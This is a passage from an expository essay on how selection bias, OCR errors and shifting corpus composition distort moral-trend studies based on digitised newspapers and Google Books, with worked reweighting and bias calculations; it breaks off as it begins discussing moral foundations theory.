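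Jokes, romances and scandal would make up a growing share of the record as later libraries kept more popular print. A study of moral language could then exaggerate the decline of religious and didactic writing, or find a loosening of morals that partly reflected better preservation of popular works. This too is inference, and some of the measured shift would be real, because more laypeople did begin to read and write.

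Researchers may be able to correct some of the bias in early print. The Universal Short Title Catalogue, a database of early European printing, has added several thousand lost editions that its researchers found mentioned in documents from the period. Titles often indicate genre, so a researcher could reweight the surviving texts by genre. But a researcher could not tell from titles alone whether the surviving texts resemble the lost ones in their moral views.

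## Digitised British newspapers and the limits of reweighting

A historian of early printing can reweight surviving books by genre only where documents mention the lost ones. Victorian newspapers are much better documented. In 1846 Charles Mitchell began publishing the *Newspaper Press Directory*, a guide for businesses deciding where to advertise, and from 1856 it appeared every year. It listed the politics, price and place of publication of the newspapers then in circulation, including thousands that nobody has since scanned.

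*Bias and representativeness in digitized newspaper collections* (Beelen, Lawrence and colleagues, 2022) introduced a method for exposing hidden biases in such collections. It applied the method to provincial papers in the JISC corpus, a small, publicly funded set of scanned nineteenth-century newspapers. According to *UK Newspaper Data*, the corpus's makers planned to scan 49 titles and later added 22 more, from about 40 cities, with too few from Ireland. A follow-up, *Whose news?* (Beelen, Lawrence and colleagues, 2025), used Mitchell's directories to examine a far larger collection, the British Newspaper Archive. In 2021, the archive had about 1,600 titles and 150 billion words from 1780 to 1920.

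Mitchell left out several suffragette publications that the archive now treats as newspapers, and some publishers exaggerated how widely their papers circulated. His list is still the closest thing to a census of the Victorian press.

### Which newspapers are missing

By 2021 the archive held about 20% of the newspaper titles once printed in Britain. The proportion fell almost continuously from around 1860, as the press expanded faster than the scanned sample. It was lower for London papers than for provincial ones. These figures are based on titles because the directories do not list how many issues each paper printed.

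Comparing politics took more judgement because the directories contain about 120 political labels. One London paper, the *Morning Advertiser*, gave itself five in a few years. Beelen and colleagues grouped the labels into a few broad categories, and the four largest appear below.

| Politics | Share of titles in the directories | Share in the archive |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal | almost 40% in the 1840s, 25% in 1920 | about 10 points too high for nearly the whole period |
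| Conservative | about 20% from the late 1850s to 1890, then slightly more | too high, but by less |
| Neutral | with Independent papers, about a third from 1860 | about 5 points too low, mainly 1850–1875 |
| Independent | rare in mid-century, the largest group by the 1920s | about 5 points too low, mainly 1875–1900 |

Overrepresenting Liberal papers by ten percentage points moves an average by only a tenth of the difference between them and the papers they displace. If Liberal papers scored 0.3 on some moral scale and the others 0.6, the error would be 0.03.

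The researchers also looked for words that distinguished one political group's papers from the rest. For each year, they compared the odds of a word appearing in, say, Liberal papers with its odds in all other papers, and divided the difference by its statistical uncertainty. They repeated this on random tenths of the data and ranked highest the words that stood out consistently. Among words about morality and behaviour, the most typical of Liberal papers were "temperance", "liquor", "moral", "social" and "evils". For Conservative papers they were "desirable", "highly", "pleasure", "regret" and "liberality". The counts include advertisements, so some of the Conservative words, such as "desirable", may come from property notices. Still, the archive has too many Liberal papers, so counts of the word "moral" in it will probably be too high.

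The balance between parties could also shift within a single county. *Contextualizing Victorian Newspapers* (Beelen, Ahnert, Beavan and colleagues, 2020), a preliminary study of provincial papers, plotted the number of scanned words per year from papers that circulated in Dorset. Most of the words came at first from Conservative papers and later from Liberal ones, a shift that the totals did not show. A moral trend measured in those papers could therefore reflect a change in the papers' party. The study also found no Catholic papers in the scanned sample.

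The mix also depends on when a researcher obtained the data. The curators of the early projects wanted long-running, "serious" papers for academic users, and chose mainly partisan ones. When about a third of the present collection had been scanned, priorities shifted towards local and family history, and the archive added many Neutral papers. Beelen and colleagues found that the archive came to resemble the directories more closely as it grew. But the early collections still circulate as separate datasets, so two researchers could study "the Victorian press" using noticeably different sets of newspapers without realising it.

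### Misread words

Errors in optical character recognition distort the newspapers further. *Accessing Newspaper Data in the UK* cites a measurement of the Burney collection of seventeenth- and eighteenth-century newspapers, in which the software read 75.6% of characters and 65% of words correctly. If the wrong characters were spread at random, only about a quarter of five-letter words would be correct (0.756⁵ ≈ 0.25). The errors must therefore cluster, leaving some passages nearly clean and others close to useless.

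When software reads 65% of words correctly, a count of an average word misses about a third of its uses. The software reads a three-word phrase correctly between 27% of the time, if errors affect words independently, and 65%, if they always affect whole phrases together. Print and paper changed over time, so accuracy can change too and distort trends. Suppose writers in two periods use "duty" equally often, but the software reads 65% of words correctly in the earlier period and 95% in the later one. The measured frequency of "duty" will rise by 46%. Dividing by the total number of words does not remove the rise, because the misread words are still in the total.

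Errors are also unevenly spread among newspapers. In Beelen and colleagues' lists of distinctive words, misreadings made up 42.5% of the entries for Liberal papers, 13% for Neutral papers and 1.5% for Conservative ones. They also made up about 38% of the words typical of papers costing a penny or less, but under 1% for more expensive papers. The researchers suspect that poor paper and ink caused the errors. They warn that searches and word counts in the archive will over-represent what more expensive, more Conservative papers printed.

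These percentages show that the software did worse on cheap and Liberal papers, but not how much worse. The method picks out words that are more common in one group than in another, so even a modest difference in error rates would fill one list with garbled words and leave the other almost clean. The 42.5% figure is therefore not the share of words that the software misread in Liberal papers. A researcher could estimate the error rates by checking a sample of pages by hand for each type of paper, then divide each word count by the share of words that the software had read correctly.

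Dropping pages with many OCR errors can change the mix of papers in a corpus, depending on which pages are removed. *Representation and Absence in Digital Resources*, a study of a European newspaper collection, reports that some institutions withhold text because it has so many errors, and that they often publish too little about error rates for users to judge what is missing. In an invented example, cheap and expensive papers each supply half the pages, and a quality rule removes 30% of the cheap pages and 5% of the expensive ones. The cheap papers' share falls from 50% to 42%. If printing later improves, so that the rule removes 5% of both, their share returns to 50%. The filter would then make any moral difference between cheap and expensive papers look like a change over time.

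### Reweighting to a known list

When a reliable list of what once existed is available, reweighting can correct the mix. Suppose that papers receive a score from 0 to 1 for approval of some practice, and that Liberal papers average 0.3 and Conservative papers 0.6. Liberal papers make up 60% of the corpus but only 40% of the directory. The raw average is

0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.42

To match the directory, each Liberal paper counts for 40/60, or about 0.67, and each Conservative paper for 60/40, or 1.5. The average becomes

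0.4 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.48

If the researcher repeats this for every year, using that year's directory, she also removes any false trend caused by scanning different parties' papers in different decades. ProgressGym, a project that trains language models on nine centuries of text, also proposes reweighting as a remedy.

The corrected figure is right only if the scanned papers in each group resemble the unscanned ones. Suppose that the corpus contains a fifth of all papers, including 30% of the Liberal ones, and that the missing Liberal papers would have averaged 0.4 instead of 0.3, perhaps because curators preferred serious papers to popular ones. The true average would then be 0.37 for all Liberal papers and 0.51 for the whole press. Reweighting raises the estimate from 0.42 to 0.48, which removes two-thirds of the error, but correcting the party shares cannot remove the rest. It also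 cannot fix a Liberal score that is wrong because of misread words.

Party labels are also an unreliable basis for weights. In a conference abstract, Beelen (2022) counted 229 changes of label from Liberal or Conservative to Neutral or Independent, and 375 in the other direction. A newspaper could therefore be given a different weight even if it kept the same editor and opinions. The counts also suggest that the non-partisan press grew mainly through new titles, since more existing papers left that group than joined it.

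The directory also lists a tiny weekly and a mass-market daily as one title each. To represent readers, a researcher would need to weight titles by circulation, but Beelen and colleagues say that robust circulation figures do not exist for the years after the 1850s.

Weights can instead express a judgement about which voices matter. Radical, labour and socialist papers claimed to speak for the working classes, who made up a large majority of Victorians, but such papers were few. Their share of the archive roughly matches their share of the directories, so by that standard the archive is not biased against them. A collection with no Radical papers at all would come close to passing the same test. The researchers therefore also compared the archive with a target that gives small groups more room. For a group with c titles out of N, they calculate

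c / (N + c·p)

and rescale the results to add up to 1. The number p controls how far the target favours small groups. With 60 Liberal and 2 Radical titles in a list of 100, p = 5 cuts the Liberal lead from 30 to 1 to about 8 to 1. By this standard the archive has too few Radical papers, and the shortage grew after the 1870s. But no historical fact fixes the value of p. The researchers use this target only to diagnose bias and suggest that it could guide future scanning.

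New scanning can add papers to a corpus, which reweighting cannot. *Press Picker* (Vane, 2020) describes a tool that helped staff choose newspapers to scan from the British Library's holdings, partly to redress bias in what others had scanned. If a corpus has one Radical paper, reweighting makes it stand for all the others, whereas scanning ten more provides evidence about the others. Neither method helps represent people who had no newspaper.

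### People who had no newspaper

How far could those people's views change the result? Suppose that a corpus represents a share s of the population, with average approval m on a scale from 0 to 1, and that nothing is known about everyone else. If the rest all disapproved completely, the population's average would be sm. If they all approved completely, it would be sm + (1 − s). The true figure therefore lies somewhere between

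sm and sm + 1 − s

If newspapers represented the views of 60% of adults and the reweighted average is 0.48 on a scale from 0 to 1, the average for all adults could be anywhere from 0.29 to 0.69. If they represented only 20%, the range would be 0.10 to 0.90. The width of the range is 1 − s, where s is the share of adults represented, so scanning more pages does not narrow it.

The same reasoning limits what can be inferred about trends. If s stays constant, the population's change is s times the change in the recorded group plus (1 − s) times the change in everyone else. Everyone else's average could have moved by up to a full point in the opposite direction, so a researcher can be certain which way the whole population moved only if s times the recorded group's change is larger in size than 1 − s. That is impossible if s is half or less, so when a corpus represents a minority, even a complete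 reversal of that minority's views does not by itself prove which way the country moved.

These ranges are wide because they allow any value for the unrecorded people. A historian who has reason to think that the unrecorded people differed from the recorded ones by at most 0.2 can narrow them a great deal. With s = 0.6 and m = 0.48, the range shrinks to 0.40–0.56. This narrower range depends on the 0.2 limit, and she needs other evidence, such as court testimony or petitions, to judge whether that limit is plausible.

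Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, approaches the problem from the other side, asking how large a random sample would be as accurate as a big, biased one. His formula follows from a short calculation. Let X be each person's view, and let R be 1 for people whose view is in the record and 0 for everyone else. Let f be the share of people recorded, σ the standard deviation of views (a measure of how widely they vary), and ρ the correlation between R and X. The recorded average differs from the true one by the covariance of R and X divided by f. The covariance is ρ times the two standard deviations, and the standard deviation of R is √(f(1 − f)), so

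error = ρ · σ · √((1 − f) / f)

A random sample of k people from a large population has an average squared error of σ²/k. Setting this equal to the square of the error above gives

k = f / ((1 − f) · ρ²)

If a corpus records 1% of the population and the correlation is 0.05, then k = 0.01 / (0.99 × 0.0025) ≈ 4. On average, about four people chosen at random would give as good an estimate as the corpus. The formula uses the share of the population recorded, not the number of people.

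| Share of the population recorded | Error, in standard deviations (ρ = 0.05) | Equivalent random sample |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.50 | 4 |
| 20% | 0.10 | 100 |
| 80% | 0.025 | 1,600 |
| 99% | 0.005 | 39,600 |

Extra data eventually help, but *Unrepresentative big surveys* (2021) points out that a big dataset has great difficulty overcoming even a small bias unless it is nearly complete. The table also shows why the choice of target population matters so much. The archive covers about 20% of newspaper titles, so with the same correlation, its 1,600 titles would be as informative as about 100 chosen at random, which is a respectable sample. Its coverage of what individual Victorians thought is far lower.

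At 1% coverage, even a correlation of 0.05 is a strong bias, producing an error of half a standard deviation. If the population divides evenly for and against some practice, an error of that size means that about 75% of the recorded people approve of it, so supporters were three times as likely as opponents to be recorded. Such ratios are quite possible for historical texts. The class skew among the novelists of 1838 was at least fivefold, though their moral views may have been less skewed than their class origins.

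The usual error bars don't reflect this bias. If the population is ten million, a 1% sample is 100,000 people, and a conventional calculation would give 75% approval, plus or minus 0.3 percentage points, when the truth is 50%. For a fixed correlation ρ, the bias is roughly ρ√N times the ordinary sampling error, where N is the size of the whole population. Meng calls this the Law of Large Populations, and in the abstract of a talk for McGill Statistics (2018) he describes it as one "that we should be all afraid of". In this example, the bias is 158 times the ordinary error.

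Meng estimated a correlation of about 0.005 in magnitude for support for Donald Trump, using a large survey of American voters from the time of the 2016 presidential election. At that correlation, he calculates, answers from 1% of eligible voters, or about 2.3 million people, would be only as accurate as a random sample of about 400. He could estimate the correlation because the election revealed the true result, but no such check exists for Victorian opinions on drink or divorce. A historian can use the formula to calculate how much error an assumed correlation would cause, but not to measure the actual correlation in her sources. She also cannot borrow a correlation from another study, because the range of possible correlations narrows as the record covers a smaller share of the population. For an evenly divided population, a correlation of 0.05 is impossible if the record covers less than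 about 0.25% of people.

### Whether modelling can remove bias

The literary historian Katherine Bode objects to a general reliance on statistics, not just to any single formula. In *Why You Can't Model Away Bias*, Bode (2020) defends a scholarly approach, in which researchers investigate how a dataset came about before looking for patterns in it, against a statistical approach, which treats the patterns as enough for historical understanding with little or no such investigation. The debate was already heated in 2017, when Bode criticised large-scale text analysis for neglecting the history of books. A contributor to Post45's *Katherine Bode, A World of Fiction*, who watched the debate as a graduate student, now finds it quaint.

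The newspaper research supports her on an important point, because a statistical model can adjust for a newspaper's politics only once someone has recorded them. The scanned text did not show that Dorset's papers had changed party or that cheap papers were harder to read. The researchers learned of the party changes from a Victorian trade directory, after training software to parse its changing typography and correcting the results by hand.

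Defenders of modelling reasonably reply that even a scholarly warning about bias does not establish how large the bias is. Underwood and colleagues suspected that library buying might have caused the fall in women's share of fiction, so they checked a trade journal and found that the fall was, if anything, steeper there. A historian who stopped at the suspicion might have rejected a sound result. But the test worked because they had looked for a second list with a different history, which is much the kind of investigation Bode wants. The two sides disagree less about that case than about studies that skip such investigation.

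The newspaper researchers have become more doubtful about correction. Beelen, Lawrence and colleagues (2023), in *The ‘Environmental Scan’ at work*, proposed using the directories to create representative subsamples by price, place and politics. Two years later, Beelen and colleagues wrote that the method is designed to understand bias, not to correct it, and, citing Bode, called the search for an unbiased sample futile. Their main new reason was that words are misread unevenly. This is a good argument against claiming a perfect sample, but a weaker one against partial corrections. If a corpus has too many Liberal papers and a dated list shows by how many, an average weighted to the list will usually be closer to the truth about the press than the raw average. Despite his warnings, Meng has also worked on extracting small representative datasets from large unrepresentative ones, in *Building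 Representative Miniatures out of Non-representative Big Data* (2022).

Bode's objection is hardest to answer when researchers generalise from newspapers to society. Beelen and colleagues criticise studies that extrapolate measures of happiness or morality from newspaper data to whole societies, because many people's voices are missing and the readership changed dramatically over the century. An essay in Startwords, a Princeton journal, extends Bode's concern about the politics of digitisation to the data used to train language models. Weights from a press directory would make such a model a better guide to what Victorian newspapers printed, but would not supply farm labourers' opinions that no newspaper had reported.

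## Google Books and its changing mix of books

Beelen and colleagues could check the scanned newspapers against Mitchell's directories because they knew which titles the archive held. Users of the public Google Books data cannot make a similar check because the files do not identify the books. The files give yearly counts of words and short phrases in millions of books, and researchers have used them to study individualism, gender, urban life and moral vocabulary. The mix of books behind these counts has changed a great deal over time.

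### Three versions of the data

An n-gram is a sequence of n consecutive words, so "duty" is a 1-gram and "a sense of duty" is a 4-gram. The Google files count sequences of one to five words and treat "Duty" and "duty" as different words. Michel and colleagues introduced the data in *Quantitative analysis of culture using millions of digitized books* (2011), and Dodds's course slides, *How Google Books misrepresents socio-cultural-linguistic evolution* (2025), reproduce their chart of the book selection. Publishers had issued about 129 million editions since the invention of the printing press. Google had scanned over 15 million of them, and the researchers used 5 million, or about 4% of all editions.

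Most of the scanned books came from university libraries. According to *Characterizing the Google Books corpus*, the researchers chose the 5 million books for the quality of their OCR and metadata, such as publication dates. If cheap books were as hard for software to read as penny newspapers, this rule removed more cheap books than expensive ones.

The first version of the Google Books dataset, from 2009, has 361 billion words of English. The 2012 version has 8 million books and about half a trillion words of English. Google released a third version in 2020, with data up to 2019, and its American English set has about 9 million books. British English, English fiction and several other languages have separate sets.

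Some years have very few books. *The Dynamics of Norm Change in the Cultural Evolution of Language* (Amato, Lacasa and colleagues, 2018) uses Spanish data with 59 books for 1815 and 2,774 for 1954. With only 59 books, one long treatise can visibly change the year's figures.

Because of copyright law, the public files contain no information about individual books. Google also cut the data so that nobody could work out who wrote what.

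### One copy of each book

In *Characterizing the Google Books corpus*, Pechenick, Danforth and Dodds compare the data to a library that owns one copy of each book. A bestseller counts no more than a book of the same length that nobody read. Some books appear more than once, however, because of new editions and reprints. In the 2012 fiction dataset, the name of Frodo, the hero of *The Lord of the Rings*, first appears in the mid-1950s and then mostly declines, although the novel continued to gain readers.

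Prolific authors therefore have a lot of influence on word counts. Upton Sinclair published 11 novels about a character called Lanny Budd between 1940 and 1953. In the 2012 fiction set, "Lanny" appears more often than "Hitler" for most of the Second World War. A novelist who wrote 11 books in praise of duty would have a similar effect on a count of moral words, even if few people agreed with her.

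### The growth of scientific text

The three researchers' main concern was that the kinds of book in the data had changed. To find out which words changed most between two decades, they used the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ. Let p_i be the share of all words in the first decade that are word i, let q_i be its share in the second, and let m_i be the average of the two. P, Q and M are the full lists of these shares. The entropy of a list,

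H(P) = −Σ p_i log₂ p_i

is the average number of bits per word that the most efficient code for that decade would need. The divergence is

D(P, Q) = H(M) − ½ [H(P) + H(Q)]

The divergence is the average number of bits wasted per word by using one shared code for both decades instead of a separate code for each. It is 0 if the decades have identical distributions and 1 if they have no words in common. If all N words in a language were equally common and k of them were replaced by new ones, the divergence would be k/N.

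The divergence is also a sum of contributions from individual words. Word i contributes

m_i · ½ [r_i log₂ r_i + (2 − r_i) log₂ (2 − r_i)]

where r_i is the smaller of its two shares divided by their average. A word whose share stays the same contributes nothing, and one that occurs in only one of the decades contributes its full average share. For example, a new word that reaches 1 in 10,000 contributes 0.00005 bits. An existing word that triples from 1 to 3 in 10,000 contributes slightly less, about 0.00004.

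The researchers ranked words by how much each contributed to the difference between the 1950s and the 1980s. In the 2012 general English set, the top two were the opening and closing parentheses, both of which became much more common. References to particular years made up 19 of the top 30, and the top 60 also included "data", "model", "percent" and "technology". Parentheses, years and words like these are characteristic of academic and technical writing.

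The files distinguish capitals, so a simpler test compared how often "Figure" appears, as in a scientist's "Figure 3", with how often "figure" appears, as in a novelist's "figure in a doorway". In both the 2009 and 2012 versions of the general English set, "Figure" overtook "figure" during the 1960s. The same happened in the 1970s in the 2009 English Fiction set, which turned out to contain a lot of medical writing. "Patients", "drug" and "therapy" were among the words that rose most in that set between the 1950s and the 1980s. The researchers concluded that only the 2012 English Fiction set was largely free of professional text.

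Growth in scientific text can create an apparent moral trend. Suppose "duty" occurs 20 times per 100,000 words in general books and twice in scientific ones. If the scientific share of the text rises from 5% to 30%, the measured frequency of "duty" falls 24%, from 19.1 to 14.6, even though neither group of writers has changed. Adding any large body of text has the same effect, because each frequency is a share of the total. In the general English set, "church", "God" and "religion" became less frequent between the 1830s and the 1860s, while words associated with the American Civil War and its aftermath became more frequent. The added writing about war and government could explain part of the decline in religious words.

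Changes in type can also look like changes in vocabulary. Early printers used a long form of the letter s that software reads as an f, so "said" becomes "faid" and "same" becomes "fame". Printers were abandoning the long s in the early nineteenth century, and this change dominates the comparison of word use between the 1800s and the 1810s. Some earlier uses of "sin" will have entered the data as "fin", so "sin" would seem to become more common as printers dropped the long s.

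Scientific citations may explain one well-known result. Michel and colleagues found that mentions of "1880" took 32 years to fall to half their peak, while mentions of "1973" took only ten, and concluded that people were forgetting the past faster. They also found that the peaks were rising. The peaks do not rise in the 2012 fiction set, which suggests that citations caused the rise in the general set. Scientists in a fast-growing field cite a smaller proportion of old papers, so the faster decline in mentions may also have more to do with science than with culture.

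A follow-up paper, *Is language evolution grinding to a halt?* (Pechenick, Danforth and Dodds, 2015), found that even the 2012 fiction set contains a good deal of scholarly writing about fiction. "Gender", "lesbian", "feminist" and "sexuality" all became more common between the 1980s and the 1990s, which the researchers attribute partly to literary criticism. Someone studying sexual morality could easily mistake this rise for a change in what novelists wrote.

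The follow-up also describes an error that matters for extrapolation. An earlier study had found that words were dying out at an increasing rate. It counted a word as dead after the last year in which its frequency reached one-twentieth of its median. When Pechenick and colleagues applied this method to data ending in 1900, the estimated death rate for the late nineteenth century was about 10%. With data ending in 2000, the estimate for the same years was below 0.001%. Many words that seemed dead in 1900 were only temporarily rare. The same error could affect estimates of how many moral terms have died out in recent decades.

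### A surge in distorted thinking?

A dispute in 2021 shows how hard it is to separate a change in writing from a change in the mix of books. In *Historical language records reveal a surge of cognitive distortions in recent decades*, Bollen, ten Thij and colleagues (2021) looked for signs of the exaggerated, negative thinking that therapists associate with depression. Specialists in cognitive behavioural therapy helped compile 241 short English phrases, such as "I am a", "everyone thinks" and "still feels". Earlier research had found these phrases to be more common in the language of people with depression. The researchers translated the list into Spanish and German, where extra grammatical forms raised the count to 435 and 296 phrases.

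They then counted the phrases in more than 14 million books from the 2020 version. To adjust for the growth of publishing, they divided each year's count by the number of full stops, exclamation marks and question marks in that year's books, which is roughly the number of sentences. They converted each series into standard deviations from its average for 1895–2019, so that common phrases would not outweigh rare ones.

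In American English, use of the phrases declined for most of the twentieth century, reached a low in 1978 and then rose to almost two standard deviations above nearly every earlier level since 1900. The rise began in 1984 in Spanish and in 2007 in German. In recent decades, the chosen phrases rose well above a baseline of 10,000 random sets of phrases of the same lengths.

Bollen and colleagues had argued that the growth of technical writing should have made such personal phrases rarer, so it could not explain a rise. Schmidt, Piantadosi and Mahowald (2021), in *Uncontrolled corpus composition drives an apparent surge in cognitive distortions*, objected that the mix had since shifted the other way, towards fiction. Broadstreet's blog post *Friends Don’t Let Friends Use Google NGrams* summarises Schmidt's explanation. Older books entered the data when Google scanned them in libraries, but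 from around 2000 new books came through agreements with publishers. Publishers also sold reprints of old books, and "thou", "thy" and "thee" all spiked around 2016.

Using a regression, Schmidt and colleagues found that the more typical a word was of fiction, the more its frequency had risen. They also found that the rise of the distorted-thinking phrases matched the rise of the separate words in them. The second finding does not favour either explanation, because "completely bad" will become more common along with "completely" and "bad" whether the cause is more novels or more gloom.

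*Reply to Schmidt et al* (Bollen, ten Thij and colleagues, 2021) accepts that the researchers' phrases were about 43% more common in fiction than in English books overall. The researchers calculated that the growth of fiction would raise the phrases' frequency by only 16% between 1980 and 2019, much less than they had observed. A 16% rise still implies a very large change in the corpus. If the 43% figure held at the start and fiction then made up a tenth of the text, its share would have had to grow to more than two-fifths. The reply does not give the observed rise as a percentage, so readers cannot tell how much of the rise the 16% would explain.

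Bollen and colleagues also say that their random phrases controlled for changes in the mix of books, but this is doubtful. A random set includes some phrases typical of novels and others typical of textbooks. If the share of fiction grows, the novel phrases become more common and the textbook phrases less common, so the average may barely move. Phrases concentrated in fiction would rise above that average even if nobody wrote differently. A better baseline would use random phrases that are also 43% more common in fiction.

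Their best evidence comes from a third test. They subtracted all the counts in the English Fiction set from the English totals, and the curve hardly changed. This makes it unlikely that books Google classed as fiction caused most of the surge. It does not rule out other effects of the new supply from publishers, such as more memoirs and self-help books, or novels missing from the fiction set.

The American rise began in 1978, about two decades before the change in supply, so that change cannot explain its beginning. But the rise became steeper after 1999. Bollen and colleagues connect this with the collapse of the dot-com boom, but the change in supply would fit that date at least as well. The later part of the rise is therefore much less secure than the earlier part. Anyone extrapolating would rely most on the later part, but a change in supply can raise a series once without making it keep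 rising.

### German books in wartime

Bollen and colleagues point out that their German phrases peaked after the First World War and in 1946, as one would expect if the phrases detected distress. But wars also change what gets published. In the English data, the total number of words drops sharply during the American Civil War and both world wars, and the kinds of books still published in wartime may be unusual.

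Michel and colleagues used the German data to look for censorship. They compared how often people's names occurred in German and English books between 1933 and 1945, and reported that artists and writers whom the Nazis suppressed, such as the painter Marc Chagall, had lost prominence in German books. Koplenig (2017), in *The impact of lacking metadata*, reconstructed the composition of the German corpus around the Second World War. *Characterizing the Google Books corpus* cites his work when it warns that the missing metadata severely limit any study of censorship.

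Suppose, for example, that Chagall's name appears only in art books, and that these fall from 4% of the German text to 2% because paper is short. His name would become half as frequent without any censorship. But if art books fell by the same amount because the regime stopped publishers from issuing books on modern art, the fall would be part of the censorship the researcher wanted to measure, and adjusting for it would hide the effect. Knowing the share of art books would not settle which explanation was right, but a researcher would need it to distinguish a general shortage of art books from the removal of one painter.

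The same uncertainty affects the German peaks in distorted thinking. They may reflect fear and propaganda, a change in which books appeared, or both.

### Trends that a changing mix cannot easily explain

Some uses of the data are much safer. Amato and colleagues studied 2,541 cases in which one spelling, word or verb form replaced another between 1800 and 2008. In Spanish, for example, "quando" became "cuando" after a ruling by the Royal Spanish Academy, and in American books "center" replaced "centre". For each pair, they measured the new form's share of the pair's total uses.

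A share of this kind cancels out much of the effect of the changing mix. If scientific writing displaces novels and makes both "center" and "centre" 30% rarer, the ratio between them stays the same. A change in the mix alters the ratio only if different kinds of book use the two forms in different proportions.

The researchers fitted a simple model in which some writers always use one form, and the rest either follow an authority or copy the forms already in print. They estimated that a writer in the second group had a 20% chance of following the Academy's rulings and a 2% chance of following American dictionaries. The estimate was practically zero where no authority had intervened. Changes ordered by the Academy were abrupt, while unregulated ones could take decades.

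Amato and colleagues answered the criticism about scientific text with three checks. In American English, 71% of the changes happened before 1900, when there was less scientific text to distort them. Changes before and after 1900 followed similar patterns. Unregulated changes also followed similar patterns in American English and Spanish, although the growth of scientific publishing mainly affected the English data. Together with the use of ratios, these checks make it unlikely that scientific text produced the main result.

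The old Spanish spellings never quite disappeared, mainly because new editions of old texts kept them in print. "Quando", for instance, occurs in a book of liturgical manuscripts published in 1977. Outdated moral opinions can linger in the data in the same way, as when a Victorian sermon is reissued and is counted as new. The singular and plural of a word can also change spelling at different times. "Behavior" overtook "behaviour" almost a century before "behaviors" overtook "behaviours". Amato and colleagues leave this difference for future work, but it may arise because the plural occurs in different kinds of book.

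Moral words are harder to study this way because they rarely have exact substitutes. A writer who stops using "sin" may choose "wrong", "crime" or "mistake", which differ in meaning and in the genres where they are common.

Another defence is to look for the same trend in different kinds of text. Marten Scheffer, one of Bollen's co-authors, and his colleagues found that words such as "determine" and "conclusion" became more common after 1850 while "feel" and "believe" became rarer, and that both trends reversed in recent decades. An increase in scientific text followed by an increase in fiction could produce this pattern. But the abstract quoted in Language Log's *Language meets literature; rationality vs. experience; fiction vis-à-vis nonfiction* reports that the reversal occurred in both fiction and nonfiction. The balance between the two therefore cannot be the whole explanation, though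 the mix of nonfiction could have changed, for example from textbooks towards memoirs.

The researchers also found a similar pattern in *New York Times* articles, according to the longer extract in Bownds (2021). This is stronger evidence because the articles did not depend on Google's choice of libraries or publishers. Underwood and colleagues similarly used a trade journal to check the decline of women novelists, but the comparison is imperfect because a newspaper's mix of articles can also change.

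### The 2020 version and current advice

The 2020 version added recent years and many more books, but there is little basis for saying that it fixed the earlier problems. Academic articles accompanied the 2009 and 2012 versions, but Schmidt commented that the 2020 version seemed "basically undocumented", though he invited corrections. Benzon (2021) quotes the comment in *Historical language records reveal a surge of cognitive distortions in recent decades*, a blog post with the same title as the article it discusses. If Schmidt is right about the change of supplier, the 2020 version also has a problem in its most recent decades that the earlier debate about scientific text did not cover.

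Dodds was still teaching in November 2025 that the data misrepresent cultural change, and his slides reproduce the 2015 findings. *Characterizing the Google Books corpus* recommended either using only the 2012 English Fiction set or properly accounting for the biases of the general set. Using only fiction is a serious limitation for studying moral change because it leaves out sermons, political pamphlets and works of philosophy, where writers argued most openly about right and wrong.

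## Moral words in twentieth-century books

Psychologists soon began counting moral words in the Google Books data, but three of their studies disagree about the direction of moral change. *The cultural salience of moral character and virtue declined in twentieth century America* (Kesebir and Kesebir, 2012) reported that words for virtue were becoming less common. *Twentieth century morality* (Wheeler, McGrath and Haslam, 2019) found that moral language declined until about 1980 and then recovered. *Word embeddings reveal growing moral concern for people, animals and the environment* (Leach, Kitchin and Sutton, 2023) found a steady rise from the 1830s to the 1990s. All three used collections from Google Books, so much of the disagreement probably comes from differences in what they measured.

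### Counting virtue words

Kesebir and Kesebir expected the growth of individualism to have made moral words rarer in American books. They probably used the first version of the data, since Doll (2012), a journalist who covered the study, puts the archive at 5.2 million books. They tracked ten general words, such as "conscience", "decency" and "virtue", from 1901 to 2000. Eight became rarer, and Motherboard's *America's Books Are Less Moral, but Is America?* (2012) quotes the researchers on those eight. They then tracked 50 names of particular virtues, such as "honesty" and "patience", and found a significant decline in 37 of them (74%). David Brooks, in a Press Herald column, gives the declines as 66% for courage words such as "bravery", 52% for humility words and 49% for gratitude words.

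They tested each word by correlating its frequency with the year. This measures how steadily a word declined, not how far. A word whose frequency falls in a straight line has a correlation of −1 whether it loses 1% of its frequency or 90%.

The 74% figure also needs a comparison with ordinary words. In Language Log's *Lexico-cultural decay?*, the linguist Mark Liberman had a program pick ten words at random from Dickens's novels, including "narrow", "idler" and "squibs". Eight of the ten were rarer in the second half of the twentieth century than in the first. If 80% of ordinary words declined, we would expect 40 of the 50 virtue words to decline even without any moral change, but only 37 did.

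Ten words are too few to establish the 80% figure, because the true share could be anywhere from about half to over nine-tenths. Words from Victorian novels are also more likely than most to go out of fashion, though the same may be true of "fortitude". A better control would use several hundred words that were as old and as common in 1901 as the virtue words.

A word's share of all text can fall even as writers use it more. Liberman found that uses of "pew" rose by 65% between 1900 and 2000, but the total amount of text grew so much faster that the word's share fell by more than half. He also looked up "God" in the Corpus of Historical American English, which keeps its mix of genres roughly stable from decade to decade. The word was slightly more common there in the second half of the century than in the first.

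Michael Prinzing, a researcher at the Educating Character Initiative, reanalysed the same 50 words in American books from 1800 to 2022. Their average frequency fell by about 23 uses per million words during the nineteenth century, showed no significant change in the twentieth, and has risen since 2000. The twentieth-century average can show no significant change even if 37 of the words declined, because common words such as "love" and "justice" dominate an average of raw frequencies, whereas Kesebir and Kesebir counted each word equally. If "love" occurs 200 times per million words and "bravery" twice, a 1% rise in "love" offsets the complete disappearance of "bravery".

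The recent rise is no more reliable than the earlier decline. In Language Log's *More on trends in the Google ngrams corpus*, Liberman checked 14 words that people had cited as evidence of moral or religious decline, and all 14 rose in the last few years before 2008. Like Schmidt, he attributes the rise to Google's switch to publishers' files, which would also affect Prinzing's figures after 2000.

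The choice of starting date also affects the trends a study finds. Language Log's *Ngram morality* compares three studies that Brooks had combined into one story of decline. One dates the important change from about 1880, Kesebir and Kesebir begin in 1901, and the third begins in 1960. Liberman had found that the trends in the third study were much stronger before 1960 than after.

### The vocabulary of five foundations

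Moral foundations theory holds that people often judge right and wrong by quick intuition, and that these intuitions fall into distinct kinds. The original theory had five, which concern harm, fairness, loyalty to one's group, respect for authority, and purity.

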